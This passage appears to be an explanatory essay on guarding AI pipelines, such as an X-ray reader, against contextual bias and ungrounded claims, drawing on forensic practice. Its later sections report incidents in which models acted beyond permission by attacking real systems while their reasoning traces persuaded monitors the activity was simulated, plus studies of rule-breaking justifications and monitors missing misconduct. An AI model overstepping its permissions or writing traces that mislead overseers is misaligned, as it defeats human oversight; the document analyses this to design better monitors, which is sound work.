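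LSU was designed for facts like the low white cell count, which the model doesn't need in order to describe the film. The same is true of an earlier X-ray, which resembles a suspect's reference sample. It helps the reader judge what has changed, but it could also lead her to see an old shadow in the new film.

In the first step, the program could request a description of a standard list of areas, such as the heart, lungs and ribs, instead of a check for pneumonia. The field for each area needs a "cannot tell" option. The program should save the description where no later call can overwrite it.

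The third step exists because a letter can point to something that the reader missed. If it mentions a fall, the model may notice a cracked rib. The program should compare the old and new descriptions itself, so that a change can't go unrecorded. A log might look like this:

| Feature | Before the letter | After the letter | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sixth rib | No break seen | Possible break | The letter mentions a fall, and the rib's edge has a small step |
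| Base of left lung | Faint haze, doubtful | Definite shadow | The haze is clearer on a second look |

The first change is based on something in the film that another reader could check. The second adds no new observation, and the letter said that the consultant was certain of pneumonia. A confidence-based rule would accept the second change more easily because the model had marked the haze as doubtful. But context is also most likely to change judgments about doubtful features, so I would send both changes to a reader who hasn't seen the letter.

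The stated reasons deserve limited trust, because models in the experiment by Hao and colleagues often replaced the real reason for an answer with a more respectable one. The program can get better evidence by repeating the third step with the consultant's opinion removed or reversed, a practical version of Freeman and Strömmer's check. If the definite shadow appears only when the consultant is certain of pneumonia, the opinion probably produced it.

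The program also has to keep the film's likelihood ratio separate from the letter, or it could count the consultant's opinion twice. If the "definite shadow" would raise the ratio from 6 to 12, the program should keep it at 6 unless the reader who hasn't seen the letter confirms the change.

### When an early judgment changes a later one

Recording a model's early judgment risks influencing its next one, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input. An experiment with criminal cases shows that this effect can be large.

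Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). They always gave a rating at the end, and in half the conditions they also gave an interim rating after the first part. The researchers ran 720 trials for each combination of model and prompt and compared the results with 715 final ratings from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

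Both models and people gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The table shows how many points higher they were.

| | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The interim rating widened the gap in all three groups. The figures for the models are rough, because they come from simple averages and the random assignment didn't give every condition the same mix of cases. But the widening was statistically significant in people, and in both models after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers barely changed the results.

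Giving an interim rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders. It raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating part came last. Among people, it moved final ratings further towards whichever part they had read last.

Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help. The researchers told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating with details from the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but didn't eliminate it. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points. That increase is a little worrying for a pipeline that asks for a reason with every change, but the models had to reply with only a number, so they never wrote a justification.

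Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have anchored on their earlier output. I don't think ordinary anchoring explains the whole pattern. When the exonerating part came first, the interim rating was presumably low, and anchoring on it should have pulled the final rating down. But the final rating was higher with an interim rating than without one (5.35 versus 5.02 for GPT-5.2, and 6.04 versus 4.77 for GPT-4o). The interim rating seems to have made the later evidence count for more. Asking for it also split the case across two messages, and the researchers didn't test whether an unrelated question at the same point would have had the same effect.

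An early judgment can also bias a later one towards it. Otgaar and colleagues describe a study in which students acting as jurors tended to stick with their tentative verdicts. Mythos 5 likewise kept treating a real developer as simulated while it worked from summaries containing that claim. A film reader that has recorded "probably not pneumonia" might dismiss the consultant's letter or overreact to it. The hospital would have to test which happens.

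This is a warning for staged pipelines, but it doesn't refute LSU. Under LSU, the examiner records features of the evidence, such as where a ridge ends, without giving an interim verdict on the suspect. The models in the experiment never described the evidence. They answered the same question about guilt twice, and both parts of the case were relevant to it. LSU also uses the same order in every case, so the order wouldn't cause two patients with the same film and letter to get different results.

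Description and interpretation are easy to confuse in practice. "Consolidation", a standard radiology term for lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material, comes close to naming pneumonia. A description such as "hazy area at the left base, about three centimetres wide, blurring the diaphragm" leaves the interpretation for later. The film's likelihood ratio is much closer to an interim verdict, so the model that re-examines the film after reading the letter should receive the description but not the ratio.

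### Fresh calls, averaging and arithmetic

Starting a fresh call for each step removes the model's earlier trace, including any unobserved premises in it, but anything the program passes on can still influence later steps. If the stored description contains an invented shadow, the next call receives it as input.

The program could avoid this by giving a fresh model the film and letter without the stored description, then comparing the description it writes with the stored one. The two would differ partly by chance, so the program would need several runs of each kind. It would also lose the direct explanation of each change. A reasonable compromise is to pass on the description in routine cases and check on a sample whether leaving it out changes the result.

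Another remedy is to run the model with the evidence in different orders and average the answers. For $n$ items, let $\pi(x)$ be the items $x$ in one particular order and $y$ a possible answer. The average over all orders is

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} p(y \mid \pi(x))$$

The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three items to 40,320 for eight. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) show in *Bias by Necessity* that a random sample of $k$ orders leaves a typical error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, which is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 1 point with 2,500.

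Wu and colleagues also argue that models that read text in sequence must favour information that comes first. Their proof shows that order must affect some answers, but not in which direction, and Bessis and colleagues found that later evidence counted for more. The theory was tested with irrelevant numbers on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so it is a poor guide to how a current model would weigh a referral letter.

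Averaging across both orders is the wrong remedy for the film and the letter, because half the runs would begin with the letter, which LSU is meant to prevent. Averaging makes more sense when a model has to weigh several finished reports that all bear on the diagnosis.

Averaging the two orders also doesn't remove errors that don't depend on order. GPT-4o's final ratings, averaged across both orders, were about 4.2 without an interim rating and 5.1 with one, so a gap of nearly a full point would remain. A pipeline that evaluates finished reports should therefore collect one judgment, at the end.

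Where each report comes with a likelihood ratio, the order stops mattering, because the program can simply multiply the ratios.

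## Checking that each stated fact has a source

Even if the pipeline withholds the letter and fixes the order of the steps, the film reader could still write "no change since last year's film" without having received an earlier film. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check that each fact in the trace has a source.

The closest forensic practice is note-taking. Examiners write notes as they work and tie each observation to a numbered exhibit, so that a colleague can check it against the exhibit. Notes make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. In the Mayfield case, all five false matching points had positions on a real print. A false claim in a reasoning trace can likewise come with a real source, so a source check has to examine the source itself.

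### Turning a trace into checked claims

For the film reader, the check could have four steps:

1. Split the trace into single claims. "Haze at the left base from an infection" contains an observation and an inference, so it becomes two claims.
2. Attach to each claim whatever it rests on, which could be a line of the request, a region of the film, a record of a tool's output or an earlier claim.
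3. Send each claim and its source to a separate verifier, a model or person that labels the claim as supported, contradicted, absent from the input or impossible to verify.
4. Give a fresh call only the question and the supported claims, and have it produce the answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used these labels and derived the answer in the same way, though its models cited passages of text rather than parts of an image. The last step needs a fresh call to the model so that the rejected claims can't affect the answer.

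Some legitimate statements have no source in the input, so the check needs separate classes for background knowledge and assumptions. The table shows how it might sort claims about one film.

| Claim in the trace | What the model cites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a haze at the base of the left lung | A region of the film | Supported |
| The patient was standing | The request, which gives the position as lying down | Contradicted |
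| The haze is new since last year | An earlier film that nobody sent | Absent from the input |
| The haze is about two days old | A region of the film, which can't show this | Impossible to verify |
| Fluid can blunt the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm | General knowledge | Background, to check against a reference |
| The film belongs to the patient in the request | Nothing | Assumption, for the program to confirm |

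A claim should count as background only if it would hold for any patient, so "no previous surgery" needs a source. The program can confirm some assumptions itself, for example by comparing the patient numbers on the film and the request. The report should state any assumptions the program can't confirm, so that the doctor knows the report depends on them.

Ordinary software can check claims about the model's own actions. For example, if the model writes in its trace that it measured the heart with a tool, the software can look for that measurement in the log. Negative findings are harder to check. "No broken ribs" is a claim about every rib in the film, so the model has to cite the whole rib cage, which may be harder for a verifier to confirm than a single visible break. If the verifier rejects many negative findings, the final call will receive mostly signs of disease.

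The check also misses anything the model doesn't write down. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote about whether it had permission to attack a real company. The program should therefore require an entry for each assumption on a fixed list, such as whether the film and the request belong to the same patient.

A model can also have the right fact in its input and still report the wrong one, which Karim and colleagues call a procedural hallucination. In one test, the prompt gave the value of one key, then filler text and the value of a second key, and finally asked for the first value. With 1,024 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers restated the correct value every 128 tokens in the later filler, it got 399 right. The tests used small models and artificial tasks, so a current model may not need this help.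 But it takes little effort to put the supported claims right next to the question in the final call.

### Measuring how much a source supports a claim

A supported claim can still be overconfident, so Karim and colleagues also measure whether a source justifies the confidence the model states. The program shows the verifier the claim with the cited passage hidden, then with the passage visible. Let $o$ be the model's stated confidence, $p_0$ the verifier's probability that the input supports the claim with the passage hidden, and $p_1$ its probability with the passage shown. The measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express the gap between two probabilities $a$ and $b$ in bits:

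$$D(a \parallel b) = a \log_2 \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The claim needs $D(o \parallel p_0)$ bits of support and has $D(p_1 \parallel p_0)$. The audit flags the claim if the second number is smaller than the first.

Suppose the film reader states with 95% confidence that the patient was lying down, and cites a line saying that the patient was "too weak to stand for long". The verifier rates the claim 50% likely with the line hidden and 60% likely with it shown. The claim needs

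$$0.95 \log_2 \frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

and has

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

The line is real and relevant, but it provides only about 4% of the support the claim needs. The claim would have passed a check that only confirmed the line existed.

The test is simpler than the bits make it look. Whenever $o$ and $p_1$ are both higher than $p_0$, a claim passes exactly when $p_1$ is at least as high as $o$, meaning that the verifier, once it has the passage, is at least as confident as the model. In these cases, the hidden run changes the number of bits but not whether the claim passes.

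This lets through claims that the verifier would believe anyway. If the verifier gives "no previous surgery" a probability of 94% with its citation hidden and 96% with it shown, a model that states it with 95% confidence passes, although the citation made almost no difference. Models tend to invent typical facts like this one. The verifier must therefore judge whether the input supports the claim, not whether the claim is likely to be true. In a reading comprehension test by Karim and colleagues, the probability of support averaged only about 4% when the verifier had no evidence.

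The formula also doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering the verifier's rating. If the passage lowered the rating from 50% to 2%, the claim would score 0.86 bits, above the required 0.71, even though the passage counts strongly against it. The program should also require $p_1$ to be higher than $p_0$.

### How well the audit found errors

In their tests, Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 75% instead of the model's stated confidence. They audited traces from Mistral-7B on an artificial task of finding a value in a long prompt, and from Llama-3.1-8B on questions about long passages. For the second task, a trace had to pass under several ways of hiding the evidence, such as deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder.

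| Task | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among flagged traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value, 1,024 tokens of filler | 54.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Finding a value, 2,048 tokens of filler | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

The second row is impressive because nearly all the wrong answers were in the flagged traces. The audit was much less useful on the reading test, which is closer to real work. The flagged traces contained about 90% of the wrong answers, but the audit flagged 79% of all traces, so picking the same number at random would have caught 79% of the errors. A hospital with results like these would have to review four in five reports, and one in six of the rest would still be wrong.

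The audit may be better at finding unsupported claims than these figures suggest. A trace can reach the right answer through an unsupported claim, so some of the flagged traces with correct answers probably do contain one. To find out how many, someone would have to check the flagged claims against their sources by hand.

The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. In a further test with 200 traces at each length, the verifier's average rating with the evidence shown was 0.73 for 1,024 tokens of filler and 0.84 for 2,048. With a target of 75%, all of the 2,048-token traces passed and none of the 1,024-token traces did. A hospital would need to set the cut-off using its own cases.

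The measure also depends on the verifier's judgment. A verifier could make the same mistake as Mythos 5, which treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that a developer was simulated. The verifier would then rate the claim much higher when shown the file, and the audit would record strong support for it.

Suppose that 10% of the film reader's claims are invented and that the verifier accepts 95% of the true ones. If it also accepts 10% of the invented claims, about 1% of the accepted claims will be invented. If it accepts 60% of the invented claims because it tends to make the same mistakes as the film reader, nearly 7% of the accepted claims will be invented. The program can look for this problem by sometimes pairing a claim with a blank region or the wrong part of the film, since a verifier that still answers "supported" isn't examining the source.

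### Running the case again without the film

A model can write a convincing description of an image it never received, so the source check needs to be paired with a removal test, which doesn't rely on the trace and can be run on every live case before the report goes out. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the image, and treating the output as suspect if the two hardly differ.

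Their companion study, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), applied this idea to heart tests. It describes a system with three small models, one each for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), ultrasound and MRI. A coordinating program divides each question among them. According to the documentation for the code, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the program rewords each question three times and sends each version to the model separately. It also sends the question without the image and compares the model's confidence with and without it. If the answers to the rewordings disagree, or the model's confidence is too similar in both cases, the system refuses to answer or gives a warning.

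The reported mirage rate was 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues report that the individual heart models still produced mirages about as often as leading models, so the improvement came from the program around them. They also report that the program preserved diagnostic accuracy.

That zero rate is less impressive when the test questions have no image attached, because removing the image then leaves the request unchanged. The answers should match, and the program should flag them. Software that checks for an attached file would catch the same cases without the extra calls. A removal test is more useful when an image is present and the model may be ignoring it, and a zero rate on missing images doesn't show how well the system handles that case.

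The comparison can also raise false alarms, because some answers should be the same with or without the film. Suppose 60 of 100 films are normal, and the model writes a normal report whenever it has no film. Comparing only the conclusions would flag all 60 correct normal reports. The program could reduce this problem by requesting details that vary between healthy people, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. That figure should match the patient when the model has the film, whereas the model can only guess or decline to answer without it.

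### Swapping in another patient's test

Removal can also make a model look as if it uses an image when it doesn't. Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *ECG Mirage*, gave models the text records of emergency patients and an image of an ECG, and asked them to predict what would happen to the patient. They then repeated the predictions without the ECG, and with an ECG from another patient whose outcome was different. Let $R_+$ be the average error with the patient's own ECG, $R_-$ with another patient's and $R_0$ with none. A model benefits from the patient's ECG only if

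$$R_+ < R_- \quad \text{and} \quad R_+ < R_0$$

The table shows scores for predicting whether a patient would deteriorate within 24 hours, where guessing would score 50%. All three versions started from the model Qwen3.5-4B. LoRA, a common retraining method, adds a small number of adjustable weights to a model. The other method trains a few extra inputs that can affect the answer only through the image.

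| Training | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Extra inputs, first stage only | 63.4% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| Extra inputs, both stages | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

The second row would easily pass a removal test, since the ECG appears to add 8 points, but another patient's ECG worked just as well. This is probably because the extra inputs reach the answer only through the image, so removing the image also removes much of what the model learned in training. When Liang and colleagues let the text use those inputs directly, the score without an ECG rose to 62.2%.

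A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose LoRA. For predicting admission to intensive care, LoRA scored 74.7% both with and without the patient's ECG, while the two-stage method scored 70.6% with the ECG. The text included vital signs and laboratory results, which may have made the ECG redundant, so LoRA's unchanged score isn't necessarily a fault. But an explanation that cited the ECG as a reason for LoRA's prediction would be faulty.

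For X-rays, the program could swap in a film that radiologists have confirmed is clear in the relevant area. If the model still reports a haze at the base of the left lung, that finding didn't come from the film. A more precise version would cover only the region that a claim cites. The model should then drop the haze from its report or write "cannot tell". As a control, the program should also cover an unrelated region of the same size, which shouldn't change the finding. This design borrows from a training method described below, and nobody has tested it on live X-ray reports.

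### True statements that didn't produce the answer

The source check shows whether a trace is grounded, but not whether it is faithful. A trace that cites a real shadow would pass even if the consultant's remark determined the diagnosis. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own audit.

A removal test on the film won't necessarily reveal the problem either. The description of the shadow will change when the film is missing, because the shadow came from the film. The program would have to remove the remark instead.

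The fresh call at the end of the source check partly solves this problem, because it receives only the supported claims and the remark can't affect it directly. But the remark may already have affected which true facts the first model wrote down. If the remark led that model to list every sign of pneumonia and omit the signs against it, the final call would reach the consultant's diagnosis from accurate statements. Giving the first model a standard list of areas to describe makes this less likely, and withholding the remark from the start prevents it.

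### Training models to rely on the evidence

Developers can also train models to use the evidence they cite, but rewarding the appearance of evidence doesn't work. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. Replacing each enlarged section with one from the wrong part of the image lowered accuracy on a test of small details in large images by only 1.1 percentage points for DeepEyes and 1.6 points for Pixel-Reasoner. Inserting small mistakes into the written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

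Liu and colleagues blame rewards that encouraged zooming in without requiring the model to pick a useful section of the image. They trained a new model with a reward for choosing sections from which another model could answer the question unaided. A second part of the reward favoured small sections. Without it, the model sometimes selected the whole image, which met the first requirement but didn't single out any part of it.

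The new model chose much better evidence. A judge could answer from only the image sections it chose 76% of the time, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Yet replacing those sections with wrong ones lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8. The model had learned to show good evidence without depending on it much, perhaps partly because the full image remained in the input and the model could still read the answer there. The researchers also found no consistent link between faithfulness and accuracy.

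Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, trained a model more directly to notice when evidence was missing. They used three versions of each image:

| Version of the image | What earns a reward | What earns a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A correct answer, with boxes around the relevant evidence | "Unknown", or boxes in the wrong place |
| Relevant evidence covered | "Unknown" | Any other answer, with a larger penalty if it is correct |
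| Something irrelevant covered | The same as for the complete image | The same as for the complete image |

The third version stops the model from learning to answer "unknown" whenever part of an image is covered. The penalty is larger for correct answers because a model that answers correctly without the evidence is relying on something else.

On 1,500 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence, the trained model gave a correct answer while pointing to the wrong evidence 5.6% of the time, compared with 11.0% for DeepEyes and 11.6% for GRIT, another model that marks its evidence. When the researchers covered the marked evidence, the trained model answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT. Training also raised the model's overall accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8%. Some of the questions came from the same collections as the training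 material, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar images.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version with rewards for correct answers and the right format, but not for "unknown" or for choosing the right region. It reached 56.8%. This is close to a direct test of whether rewarding only correct answers encourages models to ignore missing evidence. But the full version added both missing rewards at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

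The second stage of training in the ECG study instead teaches the model to assign the correct outcome a higher probability with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. As Liang and colleagues recognise, a developer could widen that gap by making the model worse with the wrong ECG. In the deterioration test, most of the change was an improvement with the patient's own ECG. The second stage raised that score by 4.1 points and lowered the score with the wrong ECG by 1.6, though each score is uncertain by about 2 points.

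Of these methods, the one Xu and colleagues use in *DeFacto* is the most relevant to unobserved premises, because it rewards the model for answering that it can't tell. To train the film reader this way, developers could cover the area of a known finding, or supply a blank film, and reward the answer "cannot assess". They would still need the run-time checks, since the trained model in *DeFacto* answered more than a third of the questions after the researchers had covered the evidence.

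## Having the work reviewed by someone who has not seen the argument

Someone reading an X-ray film can cite a shadow that is really there, and the citation can pass every source check, but the conclusion they draw from it can still be wrong. A second reader might catch the mistake, but may be less likely to after reading a persuasive argument for that conclusion.

### Blind re-examination and ordinary verification

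Forensic laboratories often ask a second examiner to verify a result, and that examiner usually knows what the first one concluded and may also know the context of the case. In blind re-examination, someone who knows neither repeats the key judgments. Thompson studied this method, as well as the use of case managers and sequential unmasking. Blind re-examination lets the first examiner see the whole case, so it is useful where a laboratory can't keep the context from everyone.

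The two methods differ in how much the second examiner's agreement is worth. That depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{agrees} \mid \text{first examiner right})}{p(\text{agrees} \mid \text{first examiner wrong})}$$

Suppose a blind examiner agrees with 90% of correct conclusions and 10% of wrong ones, so agreement is 9 times as likely when the conclusion is correct. An examiner who knows the first result might agree with 98% of correct conclusions and 70% of wrong ones, which makes agreement only 1.4 times as likely when the conclusion is correct. If the first examiner is right 95% of the time, agreement from the blind examiner raises the probability that the conclusion is correct to 99.4%, while agreement from the other examiner raises it only to 96.4%.

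An Oregon court applied similar reasoning in April 2024. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting.

The experiments on practitioners who knew an earlier decision mostly support the court's concern. But a colleague's opinion didn't sway the bloodstain examiners, and the fingerprint specialists in the 2009 experiment mostly became more cautious. Knowing an earlier decision therefore doesn't always influence practitioners, and when it does, it doesn't always make them agree with it.

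The earlier decision can also come from a machine. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers searched a database for unknown fingerprints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. The order was random, so real similarity can't explain this.

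Blind re-examination doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. Mayfield's print resembled the one from Madrid, and a blind examiner would have seen the resemblance too. The choice of cases can also reveal the first result. If a hospital sends only suspected pneumonias for a second reading, the second reader knows what the first one found. The hospital needs to include some films that the first reader called normal.

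### How bias spreads from one person to the next

Dror and colleagues distinguish two ways bias can spread through an investigation. In a bias cascade, the same irrelevant information passes from one stage to another. For example, police might tell a crime-scene investigator that a suicide was a homicide, and the investigator might then overlook evidence of suicide. If the pathologist hears the same thing, it could bias the autopsy too.

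In a bias snowball, each person who has been influenced then influences others. For example, a DNA examiner hears that an eyewitness identified the suspect, and a fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result. The table applies the distinction to the X-ray.

| | Film reader receives | Second reader receives | Doctor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The consultant's opinion | The consultant's opinion | The consultant's opinion |
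| Snowball | The consultant's opinion | The opinion and the film reader's report | The opinion and both reports |

In the snowball effect, the doctor appears to have three sources that agree, but the consultant's opinion may have shaped all of them, so the doctor can count the same evidence more than once.

Preventing a bias cascade requires different people at each stage, who pass on only what the next stage needs. Preventing a bias snowball also requires that examiners not see one another's conclusions. Dror and colleagues would have a detective, a jury or a case manager combine those conclusions.

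*Biased and Biasing* adds that influence can run backwards, as when prosecutors press an examiner to reconsider a result. Software could do this in every case by returning each report that disagreed with the referral letter and accepting the first version that agreed. The letter's opinion would then be recorded as the film reader's finding.

Dror compares separate checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up, and argues that shared information lines them up. The account is conceptual and doesn't measure how much bias grows in real cases, but its main point holds for any set of checks. Three reviewers who depend on the same opinion offer less protection than three who don't.

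### A monitor that believed the trace

A monitor that reads a model's trace is much like a verifier who has heard the first examiner's argument. Anthropic tested whether one of its own monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. This monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts afterwards for misconduct, then applies a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the trace and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

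According to Anthropic, the trace convinced the monitor that the activity was permitted by describing the environment as simulated. The comparison is strong evidence that the trace made the difference, because the rest of the transcript stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the monitor is better without traces, because we would also need to know how often the monitor flags permitted actions in hacking exercises.

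That rate could be high. Anthropic also has classifiers that stop users from hacking with Claude. When the researchers ran these classifiers on the actions alone, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each of three incidents, including many from before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag too much.

The internal research model's incident had the opposite result. The monitor would have flagged it, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or tool results, perhaps because they didn't make the harm clear. Removing every reasoning trace would therefore have helped the monitor catch the other incident but made it miss this one.

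An earlier experiment shows how training can produce misleading traces. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to do things such as comply with harmful requests. They then gave it written rules that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and wrote more justifications for doing so. In one trace, the model wrote that a racist essay would help society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

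Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of the model as the monitor. It sometimes recognised a violation when it saw only the rules and the answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the trace. These cases became more common during training. Their count leaves out cases in which the trace helped the monitor, so it doesn't show whether traces did more harm than good overall.

A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. But Mythos 5's trace still misled Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than either of these monitors, so a better monitor does not necessarily solve the problem. The difference may be that the claim that a racist essay is good for society is obviously weak, whereas a claim that a hacking exercise is simulated is usually true.

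Howe and Carroll also point out that even a faithful trace can mislead a monitor. If a model reasoned its way into breaking a rule, an accurate record of that reasoning could lead the monitor to approve the violation. Traces can also mislead models that judge whether web agents have completed their tasks. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing only an agent's written reasoning, with its actions and screenshots unchanged, led such judges to accept many failures as successes.

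### What monitors lose without the trace

Traces also reveal misconduct that doesn't show in an agent's actions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors with and without access to the trace on agents that had a hidden side task. The trace improved detection when an agent mentioned the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls gave no sign of it. The researchers still used actions alone as their main setting, because traces may be unavailable or unfaithful.

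OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader comparison. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what GPT-6 Astra had done, using its trace, its actions or everything it had written. OpenAI scored the answers with a measure based on

$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor detects and TNR is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything has a TNR of zero and so scores zero. Monitors with the trace or the full record did substantially better than those with actions alone.

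Some of this advantage comes from the choice of questions. Many tests are meant to determine whether a hint influenced the model's answer or which steps it took to solve a problem, and actions often can't show this. A hospital would have the same difficulty finding out whether the consultant's opinion influenced a report, but it could check whether the system deleted a patient's file by looking at the system's actions.

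*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for the gap. In selected examples from a small model, the trace explicitly linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the final answers left out that link, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation.

But the trace doesn't always contain the evidence. In one set of OpenAI's tests, health questions came with a patient's opinion, which shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers even though the reasons in its traces looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor should read the final answer as well as the trace.

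A stronger monitor can't make up for information missing from the trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models whose training rewarded something other than the stated goal. Monitors mostly failed by missing the resulting misconduct, because the traces seemed consistent with the stated goal. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two scores, each on a 0-to-1 scale, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

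Traces can also cause false alarms. In OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor wrongly flagged some honest runs by GPT-5.6 Sol because the traces described shortcuts the model had tried and then reversed. A monitor given only the trace can also miss an approval the user gave in a later message.

Developers should therefore test the same monitor with different inputs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that they report results for a monitor that sees only the actions, only the trace, and the full record, and that they include a scenario in which the trace contains biased reasoning. Without that scenario, a developer could measure how much traces help the monitor without finding out how much they can mislead it.

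### Three ways to arrange the review

A monitor could judge the actions and raw evidence, record its verdict, and only then read the trace. This applies linear sequential unmasking to the reviewer. The monitor could then raise its level of concern because of anything in the trace, but could lower it only if the trace points to something the monitor can check elsewhere.

In the internal research model's incident, the actions might have looked harmless at first, but the monitor would then have seen the harm in the trace. In the Mythos 5 incident, the actions would have looked alarming, and the monitor would then have read the model's excuse that it was in a simulation. The monitor would have to check that excuse against a record such as the network log, because Anthropic's prompt contained the same false statement.

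This design keeps all the context but withholds some of it until later in the review. It leaves more false alarms than a monitor that accepts the model's explanations, because even an honest explanation won't clear a flag without other support. In the X-ray example, a second reader would describe the film, then read the first report, and read the trace only if the description and the report disagreed.

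Another option is to use two monitors, one with only the actions and raw evidence and one with everything. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful. The monitor without the trace catches 50% of these and the other catches 60%, and each wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| When the program raises an alarm | Harmful runs caught | False alarms |
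|---|---|---|
| The monitor without the trace flags the run | 5 | About 500 |
| The monitor with everything flags the run | 6 | About 500 |
| Either monitor flags the run | 8 | About 970 |
| Both monitors flag the run | 3 | About 25 |

Requiring both monitors to agree would defeat the purpose, because a trace that persuades one monitor could then cancel the other's alarm. Acting on an alarm from either monitor catches the most harm but creates nearly twice as much work. In practice, the two might share many false alarms because they see the same actions. They might also share blind spots, particularly if both use the same model.

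The program could instead give each piece of evidence to a fresh instance of a model that has seen nothing else. This prevents an assumption from building up over a long task. In Anthropic's experiment with isolated evidence, fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognised most signs of the real internet.

This method also loses the most context. An instance that sees one command can't tell whether the user approved it ten steps earlier, or whether several harmless-looking commands add up to an attack. A permitted attack on a practice server may look the same as a crime. The program can reduce false alarms by giving every instance the list of permitted targets, but detecting patterns across steps would still require a monitor that sees the sequence. The method is better for checking facts, such as whether a website is real, than for judging whether an action was acceptable. It would work fairly well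 for the separate regions of a film, although a radiologist sometimes needs to consider several regions together.

### Settling disagreements

When reviewers disagree, the program shouldn't send the objection back to the film reader and ask for a new answer. If the film reader changes the answer to match the objection, the hospital has one opinion recorded twice. Taking a vote among more copies of the same model has a similar weakness, because they may all make the same mistake.

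The program should first identify the exact point in dispute. If two monitors disagree about whether a server was in bounds, ordinary software can check the list of targets. If two readers disagree about a shadow on a film, a radiologist should look at the film without knowing which reader reported what. She could then read both descriptions, without labels, in case either reader noticed something she missed.

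Some disagreements will remain, and the report should then describe the shadow as doubtful and leave the treatment decision to the doctor. For an AI agent, the program should hold back any action that is hard to reverse until someone has settled the dispute. Waiting to publish a software package does little harm, but waiting could seriously harm a patient who needs urgent treatment, so the hospital has to set time limits and defaults in advance.

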